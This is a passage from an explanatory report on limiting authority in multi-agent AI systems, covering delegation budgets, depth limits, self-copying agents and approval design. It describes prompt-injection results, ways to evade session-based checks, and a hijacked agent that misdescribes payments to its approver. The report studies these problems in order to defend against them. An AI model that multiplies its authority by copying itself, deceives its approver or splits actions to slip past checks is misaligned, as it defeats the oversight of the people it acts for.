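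A rate limit refills every minute, so dividing it permanently among agents wastes capacity whenever one of them is idle. A shared counter at the service looks better. Exporting records can't be undone, so the budget it used should not be restored just because a reply was lost. A count of records also doesn't measure what they reveal together.

The number of agents can be a budget too. If *n* is the number of descendants an agent may have, and its children may have *n₁*, *n₂* and so on, the rule is:

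*(1 + n₁) + (1 + n₂) + … ≤ n(parent)*

Each child takes one place from its parent's limit for itself, plus one for each descendant it is allowed. If O may have ten descendants and allows R two and P three, R and P take seven places, leaving three. The total can't exceed ten, whether the agents form a long chain or a wide group. A place should become free again only once the agent using it has actually stopped.

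### What a depth limit stops

Most of the token designs limit depth instead. This prevents endless chains of sub-agents and keeps chains short enough for services to check and investigators to follow.

A depth limit does little to limit the number of agents. O could create all 84 agents directly, at a depth of one. Asor acknowledges that the token format does not limit how many children an agent may have, and leaves that to whoever issues the tokens. Asor suggests a low maximum depth, "e.g. 5", but gives no evidence for it. The limit counts the root token, so a maximum of five allows four levels of descendants. With four children per agent, that is 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 agents, compared with 20 under a limit of three.

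No experiment seems to compare the harm at different maximum depths. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested an authorization system in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hand-overs, and the system made the expected decision in all of them. This shows that the system's rules also work in longer chains, but gives no reason to prefer a limit of three or five over a limit of eight. A company could reasonably set the limit at the longest chain its tasks need and rely on budgets to control the rest.

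Muruaga also proves that a child agent can never do more damage than its parent could. The proof covers each delegation chain separately and does not add up the damage that siblings could do. By default, a child's damage ceiling is 70% of its parent's, so four children could have a combined ceiling of 280% of the parent's unless the system counts their use together.

### Copies, replacements and restored versions

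Authority can also multiply when an agent changes its own code. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and run as one process. The agent produces two new versions of itself. If both inherit the original permission, they can together spend 200 units and run as two processes, even though each stays within the original limits.

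Replacing an agent causes a similar problem if the new version starts before the old one loses its authority. A crash between these two steps could leave both able to spend. Restoring an earlier version is risky because its saved records may still show money as available that has since been spent.

Their solution is a ledger outside the agents that always maintains:

*spent by all versions + remaining for all active versions ≤ original grant*

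An agent that is copied must therefore split its remaining budget with the copy. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single transaction. A restored version gets a new identity but does not get back money already spent. If P has spent $400 of its $500 and the company restores the version from that morning, the restored P can spend only $100.

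Zhu and Wang's prototype gave the right answer in all 32 test cases. A simpler rule, which compared each new version only with the old version's limits, got 29 right and missed the case of two copies sharing one grant. A small difference was to be expected, because 24 of the 32 cases concern a change to a single agent. The researchers wrote the cases and the simpler rules themselves, so the scores mainly confirm the logic. In another test, they interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and after each restart only one version, old or new, was active.

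They also put the ledger around one modified copy from each of two public self-modifying systems. After each copy replaced the old version, the ledger rejected the old version's requests. The ledger allows each new version only one parent, so it would not cover an agent that merged the code and permissions of two others.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Some harm depends on which actions are combined rather than how many are taken. Reading a confidential document and sending an email outside the company may each be allowed, but doing both could leak the document. Muruaga's system records the kinds of action agents take in a session and refuses prohibited combinations. It can also prohibit longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to a file and then sending the file.

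The history has to cover all the agents in the task, because if R reads a document and P sends the email, neither agent's own history contains both steps. Agents working at the same time also have to wait while the system checks their actions one by one. Otherwise two actions could each pass before the system has recorded the other. A shared balance requires the same kind of communication.

On InjecAgent, a public benchmark, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of prohibited combinations, 39.9% of them succeeded. The guarantee therefore holds only if someone has listed every dangerous combination. In the 510 cases where a single permitted action caused the harm, 60.4% of attacks succeeded even with the full list.

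Attackers could also get around the system by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because each session starts with an empty history. In a test where agents did ordinary tasks while under attack, they completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks with the system on, or 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person approved some of the blocked actions.

Banning "read a stranger's email, then make a payment" would block every invoice, so Alice would have the same problem as with strict data labels. Muruaga lets the declared task lift such a ban, which would let the $450 through again.

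*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) uses a stricter method, in which the user approves a list of exact tool calls and the agent can make each one only once. In tests, some attacks began with permitted reading steps but failed when they needed a call that was not on the list or that the agent had already used. AID-Guard also blocked all 44 complete attacks submitted to it directly, and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests.

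With the lists in place, the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 41 to 20 out of 48 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42 to 25 for Qwen3 Max, even though Tong and colleagues had built the lists from the benchmark's own correct answers. Most of the additional failures occurred because the model called a permitted tool with slightly different values.

A separate run tested a looser list, which fixed the type of each call and allowed three uses. Compared with exact single-use lists, it raised completed tasks from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. None of the 864 attack runs across the different lists succeeded, but this is weaker evidence of protection than it seems, because earlier attacks on the unprotected models had succeeded in only 1 and 7 of 144 runs. An exact list looks too rigid for most work but suits payments better, because the payee and amount should not vary.

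### When Alice should approve again

Alice shouldn't have to approve every payment, since she asked for the March invoices to be paid. She should have to approve again before P pays anyone who is not on the list or exceeds the total. She should also have to approve before an agent deletes records that nobody can restore, sends data to a new recipient, or reads the whole mailbox when she allowed one folder. These actions are hard to undo or go beyond her original request.

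*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that people should decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review and which no agent may take. Muruaga turns this into a score based on how reversible an action is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data is. Actions that score above a threshold need approval, and Muruaga suggests setting it so that fewer than 15% of actions require approval and fewer than 1% wrongly go ahead without it. These figures are targets, and 15% may be far too many, since Alice could get about 250 requests if 84 agents each take 20 actions.

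This is a serious weakness because NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow". Neither study measured how well people would cope. Muruaga simulated the approvals, and Tong and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so both sets of results show only what happens if the approver decides correctly.

Alice also needs to see accurately what she is approving. A request from D may reach her through C, P and O. If O's model writes the explanation, a hijacked O could describe an outsider as an existing supplier. In AID-Guard, trusted software displays every field that affects the permission, and the user signs that exact version. Each approval in Muruaga's scheme works only once and contains a fingerprint of the action, its target and its values, so P can't get approval for $400 and then pay $4,000.

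An approval should also produce only one payment. Suppose Alice approves $400, the service pays it, and the reply gets lost. If P tries again, the supplier may receive $800. AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved while the outcome is unknown, and allows a replacement only after the service confirms that the first payment did not happen and blocks it from happening later. If the service cannot confirm this, the approval stays reserved until somebody investigates. The prototype behaved as expected in 210 trials with the test version of Stripe, a payment service, but it increased the time for a typical operation from 2.9 seconds to about 6.8.

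General guidance covers these limits only in part. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, lists "Identity and Privilege Abuse" as ASI03 in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). It recommends short-lived permissions for specific tasks, a new check at each privileged step, and human approval for high-privilege or irreversible actions. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also favours explicit delegation and narrower permissions at each hand-over, but it gives more weight to the risk that people will receive so many requests that they approve them without reading them.

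The two documents differ mainly in emphasis, and neither sets a maximum depth, a maximum number of sub-agents or a rule for sharing a budget. Muruaga, who contributes to OWASP, notes that its lists identify threats without defining how a running system should enforce limits. For the March invoices, Alice could approve one list of 12 suppliers with the amount for each, and the payment service could refuse anything that is not on the list or that she has already paid. She would make one decision instead of 12, and the stranger's extra $450 would need a separate request.
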